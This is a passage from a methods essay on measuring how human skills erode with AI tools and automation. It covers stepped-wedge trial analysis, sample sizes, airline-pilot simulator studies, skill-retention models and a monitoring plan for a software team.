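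Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out exactly what the constant-effect model estimates. It is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time, and some of the weights can be negative. For this layout, their formula gives:

| Exposure time | True effect | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
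| 2 periods | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3 periods | −3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 4 periods | −4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The longest exposures, which matter most for the long-run question, get negative weights, so harm at those exposures raises the estimate. If the tool had no effect for two periods, then lowered scores by two points in the third and four in the fourth, the estimate would be 0.2 + 0.8 = +1, and researchers would report that the tool had improved people's skill.

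The weights depend on how the model treats lasting differences between groups. Those in the table apply when each group has its own fixed effect. If the model instead assumes no lasting differences, the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the effect of four-period exposure doesn't count towards the estimate. That estimate is −1.5, which is closer to the truth but still too small. Hussey and Hughes's random effects usually give an estimate between the two. It moves towards −0.5 as the groups get larger, so testing more people in each group can make the bias worse.

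Kenny and colleagues also reanalysed two real trials. In one, twelve Australian hospital wards lost their weekend health services at staggered dates. The estimated increase in patients' length of stay was about 12% under the constant-effect model and about 26% under a model that lets the effect vary with exposure time. The other trial, which Hussey and Hughes had used to illustrate the design, took place in Washington State and let people with sexually transmitted infections get treatment for their partners without the partners having a medical examination. Switching from the first model to the second changed the estimated effect on infections from a slight reduction (odds ratio 0.95) to an increase (1.17), though both intervals include 1, which means no effect.

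The remedy is to replace the single θ with a separate effect for each exposure time:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + δₛXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here s is the number of periods that group i has had the tool by period j. In the example, this model correctly estimates the effects as −1, −2, −3 and −4. Their average is −2.5, while the average across the ten cells is −2, because the layout contains more short exposures than long ones. Researchers should say in advance which summary they will report, or, better still, show all four estimates. If the whole loss appears at the first test and never grows, frustration at losing the tool or a change of habit is a more plausible cause than a slow decay of skill.

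Kenny and colleagues advise against using the constant-effect model for main analyses unless there is good reason to expect an immediate effect. They also describe a compromise in which the effect may change up to a certain exposure time and then stays constant. This makes estimates more precise, but researchers would have to know when skill stops eroding, which is one of the things they are running the trial to find out.

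### When the tool changes during the trial

Estimating effects by exposure time assumes that one period of use has the same effect whenever it happens. This is doubtful for AI tools because developers keep updating them. Afshar and Baumann warn that nobody could guarantee that the scribe worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2, and that the vendor could change it without notice. They monitored two-week stretches of usage data for sudden shifts.

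A calendar-time effect depends on the date rather than on exposure time. In *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, Lee (2024) found that analysing such an effect by exposure time can badly misestimate it and even get its sign wrong. Modelling an exposure-time effect as a calendar-time effect is just as dangerous.

Suppose a new version of the checking tool arrives at the start of period 5, takes over more of the work and lowers everyone's skill by two extra points. All four groups have the tool by then, so their scores fall equally and β₅ includes the whole loss. If the new version arrives in period 4 instead, group 4 doesn't have the tool yet, so comparing it with the other groups can show the extra loss. Researchers can also compare group 1 in period 2 with group 3 in period 4. Both have used the tool for one period, so a larger loss in group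 3 would suggest that the new version does more harm. However, with only one group in each position, chance could produce the same difference.

Keeping the tool fixed for the length of the trial is simpler, if the vendor allows it. The result would then apply to a version that may be out of date by the time anyone reads it, but it would be clear what the researchers had tested.

### How long a waiting group can last

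In this layout, researchers can compare at most three periods of exposure with a group still waiting. They can do this at the end of period 4, when group 1 has had the tool since period 2 and group 4 is about to get it. If each period lasts three months, three periods is nine months of use. Group 1 reaches four periods of use in period 5, but by then everyone has the tool.

The model with separate effects still estimates the effect of four periods of use. It takes group 4's score in period 5, adds back the drop measured after one period of use in the earlier groups, and treats the result as the score group 4 would have had without the tool. In the example, that score is 69 + 1 = 70, and group 1's score of 66 is four points lower. The calculation works only if one period of use lowers scores by the same amount in period 5 as it did before.

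Longer periods would help, and Hussey and Hughes recommend making each one long enough for the full effect to appear before the next group starts. That is good advice for a treatment that works within months, but skill may fade over years, and even with two-year periods this trial would last ten years.

A parallel trial with a lasting control group is better for long exposures. Half the groups get the tool in period 2 and the other half go without it until the study ends, so there is a direct comparison even after four periods of use. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* kept a control group for about 12 weeks in 2025, at 16 clinics in Kenya. Of 103 clinical officers, 52 had help from a large language model and 51 did not. The trial measured how often treatment failed, and found no significant difference between patients whose clinical officer had the model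 (2.2%) and those whose officer did not (2.0%). A test of all 103 officers without the model at the end would have directly estimated the effect of prior use, though only for a few weeks of exposure.

The two designs also need different numbers of people. The comparison below assumes four equal groups and five tests in both designs. It also assumes that the analysis removes lasting differences between groups and that the remaining errors are independent from one period to the next.

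| Effect to estimate | People needed in a stepped-wedge trial, relative to a parallel trial |
|---|---|
| One constant effect | 0.5 times as many |
| Effect after 1 period | 0.4 times |
| Effect after 2 periods | 0.7 times |
| Effect after 3 periods | 1.3 times |
| Effect after 4 periods | 2.3 times |

The stepped wedge is efficient for estimating immediate effects and effects in the first periods of use. It becomes inefficient at long exposures, where a loss of skill is most likely to show. Only one cell of the layout has four periods of use, and the estimate for that exposure also includes the uncertainty from the estimates for all shorter exposures.

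Researchers can reduce the problem while keeping the staggered start. Kenny and colleagues found in simulations that continuing to test after the last group has started makes the long-run estimate considerably more precise, although no group is still waiting for the tool by then. A more direct solution is to add a fifth group that gets the tool only after period 5. Researchers could then compare people who have used the tool for four periods with people who have not yet used it. Everyone still gets the tool in the end, which should make the trial easier for staff to accept.

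### How many people it takes

Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′. The reviewers described earlier had a d′ of 1.645, which gives a skill of 2.71. In the simulation, 15% of trained skill disappears in a period with no practice or training, which would lower these reviewers' d′² by 0.37. If their false-alarm rate stayed the same, they would catch about 45% of faults instead of 50%.

One test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Squaring a number multiplies a small error in it by roughly twice the number, so the standard error of d′² is about 2 × 1.645 × 0.25 = 0.8, more than double the loss in one period. One person's scores are therefore almost useless for judging whether that person has declined, and researchers have to average over many people.

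The simplest case is a trial with two equal groups, one with the tool and one without, in which everyone takes a test before and another one period later. Each person's change contains two test errors, so its variance is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level,

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.28 ÷ 0.37² ≈ 147

The trial needs 294 people in total. Each of them judges 400 cases, which makes nearly 118,000 judgments. The requirement changes a great deal with the details, as these examples show (the second and third changes use invented values):

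| Change to the trial | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 147 |
| True changes in d′² vary between people, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 176 |
| People work in teams of ten, and changes within a team have a correlation of 0.05 | 214 |
| Each test has 400 sound cases instead of 100 | about 65 |
| The second test comes after three periods instead of one | 23 |

The figure of 147 assumes that the true change in skill is the same for everyone in a group. But some people will keep practising and others won't, which adds variation that a longer test can't remove.

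It also treats people as independent, although colleagues share managers, workloads and habits. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' changes. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each side of the trial needs 22 teams. With teams of 50, the same correlation would raise the factor to 3.45.

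Longer exposure helps most. If 15% of the remaining trained skill disappears in each period, the total loss after three periods is 0.95, and 23 people per group are enough to detect it. Longer exposure also favours a lasting control group, because a stepped wedge needs more people than a parallel trial at three or more periods.

These figures are for a parallel trial and don't apply directly to a stepped wedge. Hussey and Hughes give a power formula for that design, but it assumes a constant effect and would overstate the trial's power. They show that power drops even when the effect takes only three periods to develop fully. For a gradual loss, researchers would do better to simulate the whole trial, including the separate effect for each exposure time, before deciding how many teams to recruit.

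Large tests also give people more of the unaided practice that can hide a loss of skill. Here, five tests of 200 cases add up to 1,000 cases, which may be most of the unaided practice that tool users get. The Washington trial surveyed different people in each period, and a skill trial could similarly test a random fifth of each team each time. It could then no longer compare each person with their own earlier score, and it would need more people.

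### Teams that talk to each other and people who don't wait

Spillovers occur when the tool affects people who don't have it yet. A waiting team might pick up tips from a neighbouring team, borrow that team's access, or gain a member who has used the tool for months. Gan and Gan would therefore randomise clusters of teams that work closely together, so that most contact is between people with the same start date. This leaves fewer independent units, which makes the estimates less precise.

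Counting how many of a worker's close colleagues have the tool gives some idea of the risk of contamination. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month trial in which half of 7,137 office workers got Microsoft's Copilot. Licences were scarce, and the median worker had one close colleague with access, about 12% of their team. In a stepped wedge, that share rises as more groups start. Contamination is therefore worst late in the trial, when the last waiting group is the only comparison for the longest exposures.

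The control group in the Copilot trial could also use other AI tools, since ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year. Such informal use shrinks the measured effect, as secret use did in the earlier example of a year-long study. Here it also causes errors in exposure time, which the analysis depends on. If people in group 4 started using their own assistant in period 2, they would have three periods of hidden exposure before their official start. If most of the damage happened in those periods, the effect measured in their first official period would be too small.

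One solution is to choose a setting where few people already use the tool. *Impact of an interdisciplinary digital consultation platform on general practitioner referrals*, a Dutch stepped-wedge trial of an online consultation service for family doctors, took place in a region chosen partly because hardly any doctors there already used the service. This is feasible for a specialised checking tool that the employer has to install, but it would be far harder for general-purpose assistants, which people can open on their own phones. A trial of a general-purpose assistant would mostly estimate the effect of adding an official assistant to whatever people already use, and the researchers should measure that existing use before the rollout begins.

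### Adding a randomised training programme

A fall in unaided scores would not show that lack of practice caused it, so Gan and Gan suggest also randomising a training programme to see whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline. Some teams would get regular sessions of unaided checking with feedback, regardless of when they start using the tool.

Teams that are still waiting need the training too. Suppose tool users score 67 without training and 70 with it, while people without either score 70. It might look as though training had prevented the loss, but that depends on a fourth group (the scores are invented):

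| | Without the tool | With the tool | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70 | 67 | −3 |
| Training, if it replaces lost practice | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Training, if it helps everyone equally | 73 | 70 | −3 |

In the last row, the tool does just as much damage, but the training makes up for it. The difference between this row and the second matters for explaining the loss, because only the second supports the idea that the tool harms skill by taking away practice. An employer might not care, since its staff score 70 either way. Gan and Gan add that equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning, so the researchers would have to measure what people gained from the sessions.

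To distinguish these two cases, researchers have to compare the tool's effect with and without training. Estimating that difference as precisely as the tool's effect itself takes about four times as many people. The one-period test described above would then need almost 1,200 people instead of 294, before allowing for teams. A test after three periods would need fewer than 200 under the same assumptions.

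Gradual effects complicate this analysis as well. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) covers trials in which groups receive two interventions alone or together, and finds that a constant-effect model again gives an unevenly weighted average. The analysis therefore needs to track exposure time separately for the training programme. One practice session may do little for someone who has used the tool for a year, while a year of weekly sessions might prevent the skill loss entirely.

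## Regular unaided tests, from airline pilots to users of frontier assistants

A randomised rollout has no waiting groups left after a few years, when skill may still be changing. Aviation offers evidence from much longer exposure, because many airline pilots have spent most of their careers with automation that does nearly all the flying. Researchers can also use simulators to give every pilot the same weather and the same broken autopilot, which rules out a case-mix shift.

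In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteer pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows the whole route once the crew has programmed it. In parts of the session, they flew without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In another part, they navigated by radio beacons instead of the computer. All 16 had learned both skills thoroughly in training, but only two still sometimes flew without the autopilot and flight director, and none still practised navigating by beacons.

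| Task without the automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

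The first three rows cover aircraft handling, and the rest cover navigation. Pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well by hand. With everything automated, they missed 4 of 48 speed assignments and 1 of 48 altitude assignments during arrival, so flying by hand added only a few errors, and the increase could be due to chance. They navigated much worse, and only one pilot finished without a significant error.

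The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 didn't compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

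The difference between flying with and without automation measures how much worse pilots perform when the tool is removed. It doesn't show that their navigation skill has decayed, since nobody had given them the same test years earlier, and the navigation tasks may just be harder. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that does have an earlier score, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained their handling skills well, but their memory for procedures and their recognition of abnormal situations got significantly worse. Casner and colleagues warn that handling skills last only if people master them first, so their reassuring result on handling may not apply to people who train with automation from the start.

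They also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that people who stop following the route while the computer flies it lose the habit of doing so. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who were distracted that day might also have done badly at any task.

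### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) is a larger study. It compared 126 pilots at a European airline, whom the airline selected at random instead of asking for volunteers. Each flew an approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud after the autopilot and flight director had failed. A follow-up by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), *Stirring the Pot*, reprints the make-up of the four groups:

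| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted precision better than any other factor in the study, including total flight hours and time since flight school. The four groups help separate the effect of recent practice from that of age. Short-haul captains were nearly seven years older than long-haul first officers but had made about seven times as many landings. If age were the main cause, the captains should have flown worse.

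An earlier analysis by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, had no such safeguard. It compared only the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits pilots must stay within to keep their licence. That difference could be due to chance (P is roughly 0.07), although the captains' average deviations were clearly larger. The captains were also 20 years older. Their results varied much more than the first officers' did, so some captains had kept their precision despite making few landings.

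The subtitle of *Flying the Needles* states that flight-deck automation erodes flying skill, but the study doesn't isolate automation, because both fleets it compared consisted of highly automated Airbus aircraft. Long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights last longer, and this would be true even without an autopilot. The study supports the claim that people with fewer chances to practise do worse. That is one step, probably the most important, in the argument about automation, but the results don't show how much practice an autopilot takes away.

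The long-haul pilots also flew a different aircraft, the A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the heavier aircraft might even be steadier in gusts, so the difference in aircraft probably doesn't explain the gap. But nobody tested the same pilots in both.

Casner and colleagues' study and *Flying the Needles* both tested pilots at only one point in their careers, so neither can show that any individual got worse. Pilots who move to long-haul may have flown less precisely beforehand or trained in a different era. Pilots who lost enough skill to fail a check may have left the airline, which would hide part of the decline. An airline could settle much of this by testing pilots just before they transfer to long-haul and again a year later, alongside colleagues who stay on short-haul.

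### Rules that count practice

Aviation regulators have long worried about manual flying but have not always measured it. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2016), in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no method for determining how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA had encouraged airlines in January 2013 to give pilots more opportunities for manual flight, but three years later it didn't know whether they had. Its officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide data supported this.

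The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. Formal tests didn't ensure that pilots flew manually either. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could to avoid mistakes.

Asking people about their practice isn't a good substitute for testing them. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores for basic manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where the FAA's standard was 4.

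Some rules set a minimum amount of practice. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule, airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in a simulator. Pilots who fall short must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't specify how much of each landing the pilot must fly by hand.

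The American minimum of three landings in 90 days may also be too low to maintain pilots' skills. The European long-haul captains in the study of 57 pilots averaged 3.4 landings a month, or about ten in 90 days, yet a quarter of them exceeded the licensing limits when they had to fly manually.

Nuclear power has stricter rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires operators of power reactors to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Every year, all operators take an operating test and practise rare events, such as a loss of coolant, usually on a simulator. The shift requirement measures time on duty, much of which may be spent watching, but the annual test checks whether operators can still intervene.

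### Estimating how fast skill fades

Regular tests can do more than identify people who need training. If an employer also records how much unaided practice people get, it can estimate how fast their skill fades and how much practice it takes to replace what they lose. Gan and Gan use this equation:

yₜ₊₁ = q × yₜ + uₜ

- yₜ is trained skill in period t. They measure it as the square of d′ on an unaided test, minus the score of people without the relevant training.
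- q is the retention rate, the share of trained skill that survives to the next period.
- uₜ is what practice and training add during the period.

If q is 0.9 and skill starts at 1, practice has to add 0.1 per period to keep it there. If a new tool halves that to 0.05, skill will eventually settle at 0.5, where the 10% lost each period equals the 0.05 gained. The decline is slow enough that skill is still 0.83 after four periods, so a study that stopped then would have measured only about a third of the eventual loss.

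Gan and Gan use the retention rate to calculate how much skill an organisation should hold in reserve. Suppose a checking tool fails and staff need a skill of at least 1 to do the work themselves. Skill falls by 10% per period, training that begins when the tool fails takes four periods to have any effect, and nothing else replaces the lost skill in the meantime.

| Periods since the tool failed | Staff who start at 1 | Staff who start at 1.372 |
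|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Staff who only just meet the requirement at the start are below it one period later. To meet it in all four periods, they need

Starting skill = requirement ÷ q^(L − 1) = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

where L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. With a lag of eight periods, they would need 2.09.

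The same calculation works for hit rates. Suppose a team must catch 50% of faults with 5% false alarms, and people without training have a d′² of 0.25, as in Gan and Gan's simulation. The team then needs a trained skill of 2.46. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 3.37, which corresponds to catching about 60% of faults. A team that must still catch half of all faults in the fourth period should therefore be catching about 60% before anything goes wrong.

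This is probably too pessimistic for many workplaces, because people who have to check everything themselves are also practising. Gan and Gan note that the reserve can be smaller if manual work during the interruption maintains skill, trainees are already on the way, or the tool returns sooner.

### Why noisy tests exaggerate forgetting

Regressing people's later scores on their earlier ones underestimates q when the tests are noisy, because regression to the mean looks like forgetting.

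Suppose that the true retention rate is 0.9 and that people's trained skill has a standard deviation of 0.8. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases adds an error of about the same size, so half of the variation in first scores is luck. If everyone practises the same amount, the regression gives

0.9 × 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.8²) = 0.45

People would appear to lose 55% of their skill per period instead of 10%. Putting 0.45 into the reserve formula would raise the starting requirement from 1.372 to about 11, which no training programme could meet. The regression would also overestimate the effect of practice, because a larger effect would be needed to explain why average skill hasn't collapsed.

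To remove the bias, Gan and Gan recommend splitting the first test into two halves, A and B, with different cases. Luck on one half doesn't carry over to the other, so whatever the two scores have in common reflects skill. In the simplest case,

q = Cov(later score, half B) ÷ Cov(half A, half B)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two scores rise and fall together. Here that is (0.9 × 0.64) ÷ 0.64 = 0.9, the correct answer. The halves should be on different days. If someone is ill during both, their low scores have a common cause that isn't skill, and the estimate will again be too low.

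The correction makes the estimate of q less precise. With these numbers, a standard error of 0.1 would require about 800 people. Group averages often use the data better, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out across a group. If a group has had no practice between two tests, dividing its later average by its earlier one gives q directly.

The estimated retention rate also depends on the interval between tests. If the quarterly retention rate q is 0.9, a regression on quarterly tests estimates 0.9, while one on annual tests estimates q⁴, or about 0.66, for the same people.

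### Relearning

How quickly people regain a skill may matter as much as how quickly they lose it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of workers who tend to copy more successful colleagues. Their skill grows while they work without AI and fades while they use it. Experts take up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than their unaided work, which the model values at 1.

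Returning to unaided work is harder. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, anyone who stops using it starts with almost none and may give up before becoming good enough for others to copy. At one relearning speed in the model, unaided work spreads again only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, this threshold rises to 0.49. The threshold does not depend on how quickly people lost their skill.

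Lambiotte has no data on real workers. The main version of the model also assumes that the value of AI-assisted work doesn't depend on the user's skill, which is doubtful for programmers who have to catch an assistant's mistakes. The model is still a good reason to measure recovery time, because two teams with the same low unaided score are in very different positions if one needs a week to recover and the other a year.

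### What is different about frontier assistants

A frontier assistant is a general-purpose AI assistant built on one of the most capable models available at the time. Several features of aviation make pilots easier to test than people who use such an assistant every day.

An aircraft's automation changes little from year to year, while an assistant can change several times during a study. A new model can't directly affect scores on an unaided test, but it changes how much practice people get between tests. In Gan and Gan's equation, a more capable agent mainly lowers u, the amount that practice adds, and may leave q unchanged. Last year's retention rate could then still be useful, but a forecast that assumes last year's amount of practice would be too optimistic. Employers should record which model each person used and run the current model alone on the same test cases, since a better model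 can by itself raise the tool-removal cost.

Few people remain unexposed to AI. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it. Such a company can't find a comparison group that never uses AI, and programmers elsewhere who avoid it are probably unusual in other ways. The company can still vary how much unaided work people do. That would show how much extra practice helps people who use AI, but not how skilled they would have been without it.

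The work is also changing. An engineer who used to write code may now spend the day instructing agents and checking their results. A test of writing code by hand will probably show a decline, though the job may no longer require that skill. A test of directing and checking agents would be more relevant, but nobody has scores from five years ago for comparison. It makes sense to run both tests for a year or two.

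Some people won't work without AI. METR encountered this when updating its research on how AI affects the speed of software developers. Its earlier study, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. In August 2025, it began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools, but came to regard the results as unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part. METR believes their refusal probably made the estimated speed-up too small.

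Suppose, for example, that AI saves half of all developers 10% of their time and the other half 40%, an average of 25%. If 60% of the second group refuse to join the study, the average among those who remain falls to (50 × 10% + 20 × 40%) ÷ 70, or about 19%. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

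METR was measuring the effect of removing the tool, and the bias could be worse when measuring skill. People who refuse to work unaided may include those whose unaided skill has fallen furthest, in which case a voluntary test would miss the decline it was meant to detect. They may also include excellent programmers who don't want to waste time.

The European airline avoided most of this problem by putting the simulator session on its pilots' work schedules. In the study of 57 pilots, only two of those selected dropped out, and both had reported sick. Employers can likewise schedule short tests during paid hours. Employees will be more willing to take them, and less tempted to cheat, if managers see only group results.

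### A monitoring plan for a software team

Suppose 60 engineers direct coding agents and approve the code the agents produce. The plan below would track the engineers' skills for as long as they keep using the agents. The amounts of time are rough assumptions.

The managers first decide what the team must be able to do without the assistant. In this example, if the assistant fails, the team must catch 50% of serious faults while rejecting no more than 5% of sound changes, and sustain this for four periods. Given the retention rate assumed earlier, the managers should therefore act if the team's unaided hit rate falls below 60% at the same false-alarm rate. They also write down what they will do, such as doubling the amount of unaided work, and whether they will act on the estimate itself or wait until the whole uncertainty interval is below 60%. Acting on the estimate will sometimes lead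 to unnecessary action, while waiting lets a real decline continue for longer. They make these choices before the results arrive because it would otherwise be easy to explain away a low score.

Engineers do some ordinary tasks with AI turned off. A random half do one per quarter, and the other half do two a month. Software selects the tasks at random after an engineer has accepted them, so nobody can save the hard ones for the assistant. Urgent and dangerous work is exempt. Comparing these tasks with similar ones done with AI shows how much performance in everyday work drops without the tool. Comparing the two halves' later test scores shows the effect of extra unaided practice.

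**Tests with planted faults.** Three times a year, everyone spends half a day reviewing small code changes in a separate copy of the software, so that planted faults can't reach customers. They first review 60 changes, 20 of them faulty, without AI. They then review 20 more with comments from the assistant, some deliberately wrong, to measure automation bias. Gan and Gan point out that planted faults measure only how well people find faults of that kind. The test writers should therefore draw on real incidents and keep adding new types of fault, or the team may end up like the pilots whose refresher training didn't help them with unfamiliar failures.

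**Linked test forms.** Half of the engineers take the January and July forms in reverse order, as Trattner recommended, so that a harder form doesn't look like a loss of skill. Later forms reuse some old cases, which go only to engineers who haven't seen them. If engineers do as well as before on the reused cases but worse on the new ones, the new cases are probably harder.

Usage logs record when each person uses the assistant, which model they use and how much they do by hand. They show whether the two halves differed in unaided practice and whether anyone used AI on an AI-off task. They can't establish any effect by themselves, and they miss whatever people do on their own phones.

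**A relearning period.** After the July test, 20 randomly chosen engineers, ten from each half, work for a week without AI and get feedback on their work. All 60 take the third test soon afterwards. The scores of the 40 who kept their assistants show how much retesting alone changes results. If the 20 who worked without AI improve much more, the team was probably out of practice. If they hardly improve, the skill may be gone, or some of them may never have had it. The 20 are chosen at random because the lowest scorers would tend to improve anyway, through regression to the mean, which would make any treatment look effective.

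| Part of the plan | What it identifies | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-off tasks | Tool-removal cost, and the effect of extra unaided practice | 1,680 hours (840 tasks, two extra hours each) |
| Unaided tests | Change in the team's unaided performance, whatever the cause | 540 hours |
| Tests with wrong advice | Automation bias | 180 hours |
| Linked forms | Whether the test or the team has changed | 240 hours to write and check cases |
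| Usage logs | No effect alone; they record exposure and practice | Little time, but some loss of privacy |
| Relearning week | How much performance recovers with practice | 300 hours of lost output |
| Threshold | No effect; it determines when managers act | Some unnecessary retraining |

The total is 2,940 hours, or about 3% of the team's time if each engineer works 1,700 hours a year. The AI-off tasks take up more than half of those hours, and as assistants improve, the team will give up more output for each hour it works without AI.

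With 60 people, the unaided tests would probably detect a drop from 60% to 50% of faults caught but could easily miss a drop to 55%. Comparing the two halves is harder still. Suppose both start with a trained skill of 3.4, and a year later the half with few AI-off tasks is at 2.9 and the half with many is at 3.3. The 20 extra tasks have added 0.4, or 0.02 each. Subtracting the contribution of all AI-off tasks leaves 2.82 in both halves, which is 83% of the original skill. That 83% includes whatever the engineers learned from their ordinary work with agents.

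A manager needs this information to decide how much unaided work to schedule. But a difference of 0.4 is only about four percentage points of faults caught, and with 30 people in each half, the standard error would be about as large as the difference. A company would have to combine results from about ten such teams to detect the difference. With a single team, the plan can show that skill is falling, but it would take several years to show how much practice would prevent the decline.

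Many companies already do something similar without measuring the results. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before people get access to AI, and a rule at Shell that early-career employees must frame a problem before they use AI. Nobody will know whether these measures preserve skill until someone tests the people who follow them.

### Which skills are worth testing

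One objection is that some unaided skills no longer matter. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division. None of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study still practised navigating by radio beacons, and arguably they had no need to. If an assistant is almost always available and another can replace it within minutes, 3% of a team's time is a lot to spend on preserving the ability to write code by hand.

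The objection is right about many skills, and it is a good reason not to test everything people used to do. Tests should cover what people will have to do when the tool fails or makes a mistake. Engineers who can wait for a failed assistant to come back may not need to write much code without it. Gan and Gan similarly argue that an organisation may need little or no human checking skill in reserve if it can postpone a decision, suspend the service or use a second independent checker.

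Mistakes, by contrast, come without warning. An engineer who approves faulty code doesn't realize they needed to step in, and switching to another assistant won't help if both make the same error. Someone still has to notice the fault and work out what caused it. For a team like this one, it is therefore more important to test whether engineers can find planted faults and handle unusual requests that the assistant can't than whether they can write code from scratch.

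But it is hard to know which skills the important ones depend on. Engineers may learn to spot faults in code by writing it, just as Bainbridge's operators learned how a plant behaves by controlling it. The team can test this with the monitoring plan by making every AI-off task a code-writing task. If the half of the engineers who do more of these tasks become better at finding faults in code that agents wrote, writing by hand is still worth practising, even if nobody needs the code. If they don't, the team can drop that practice and try unaided reviewing instead.
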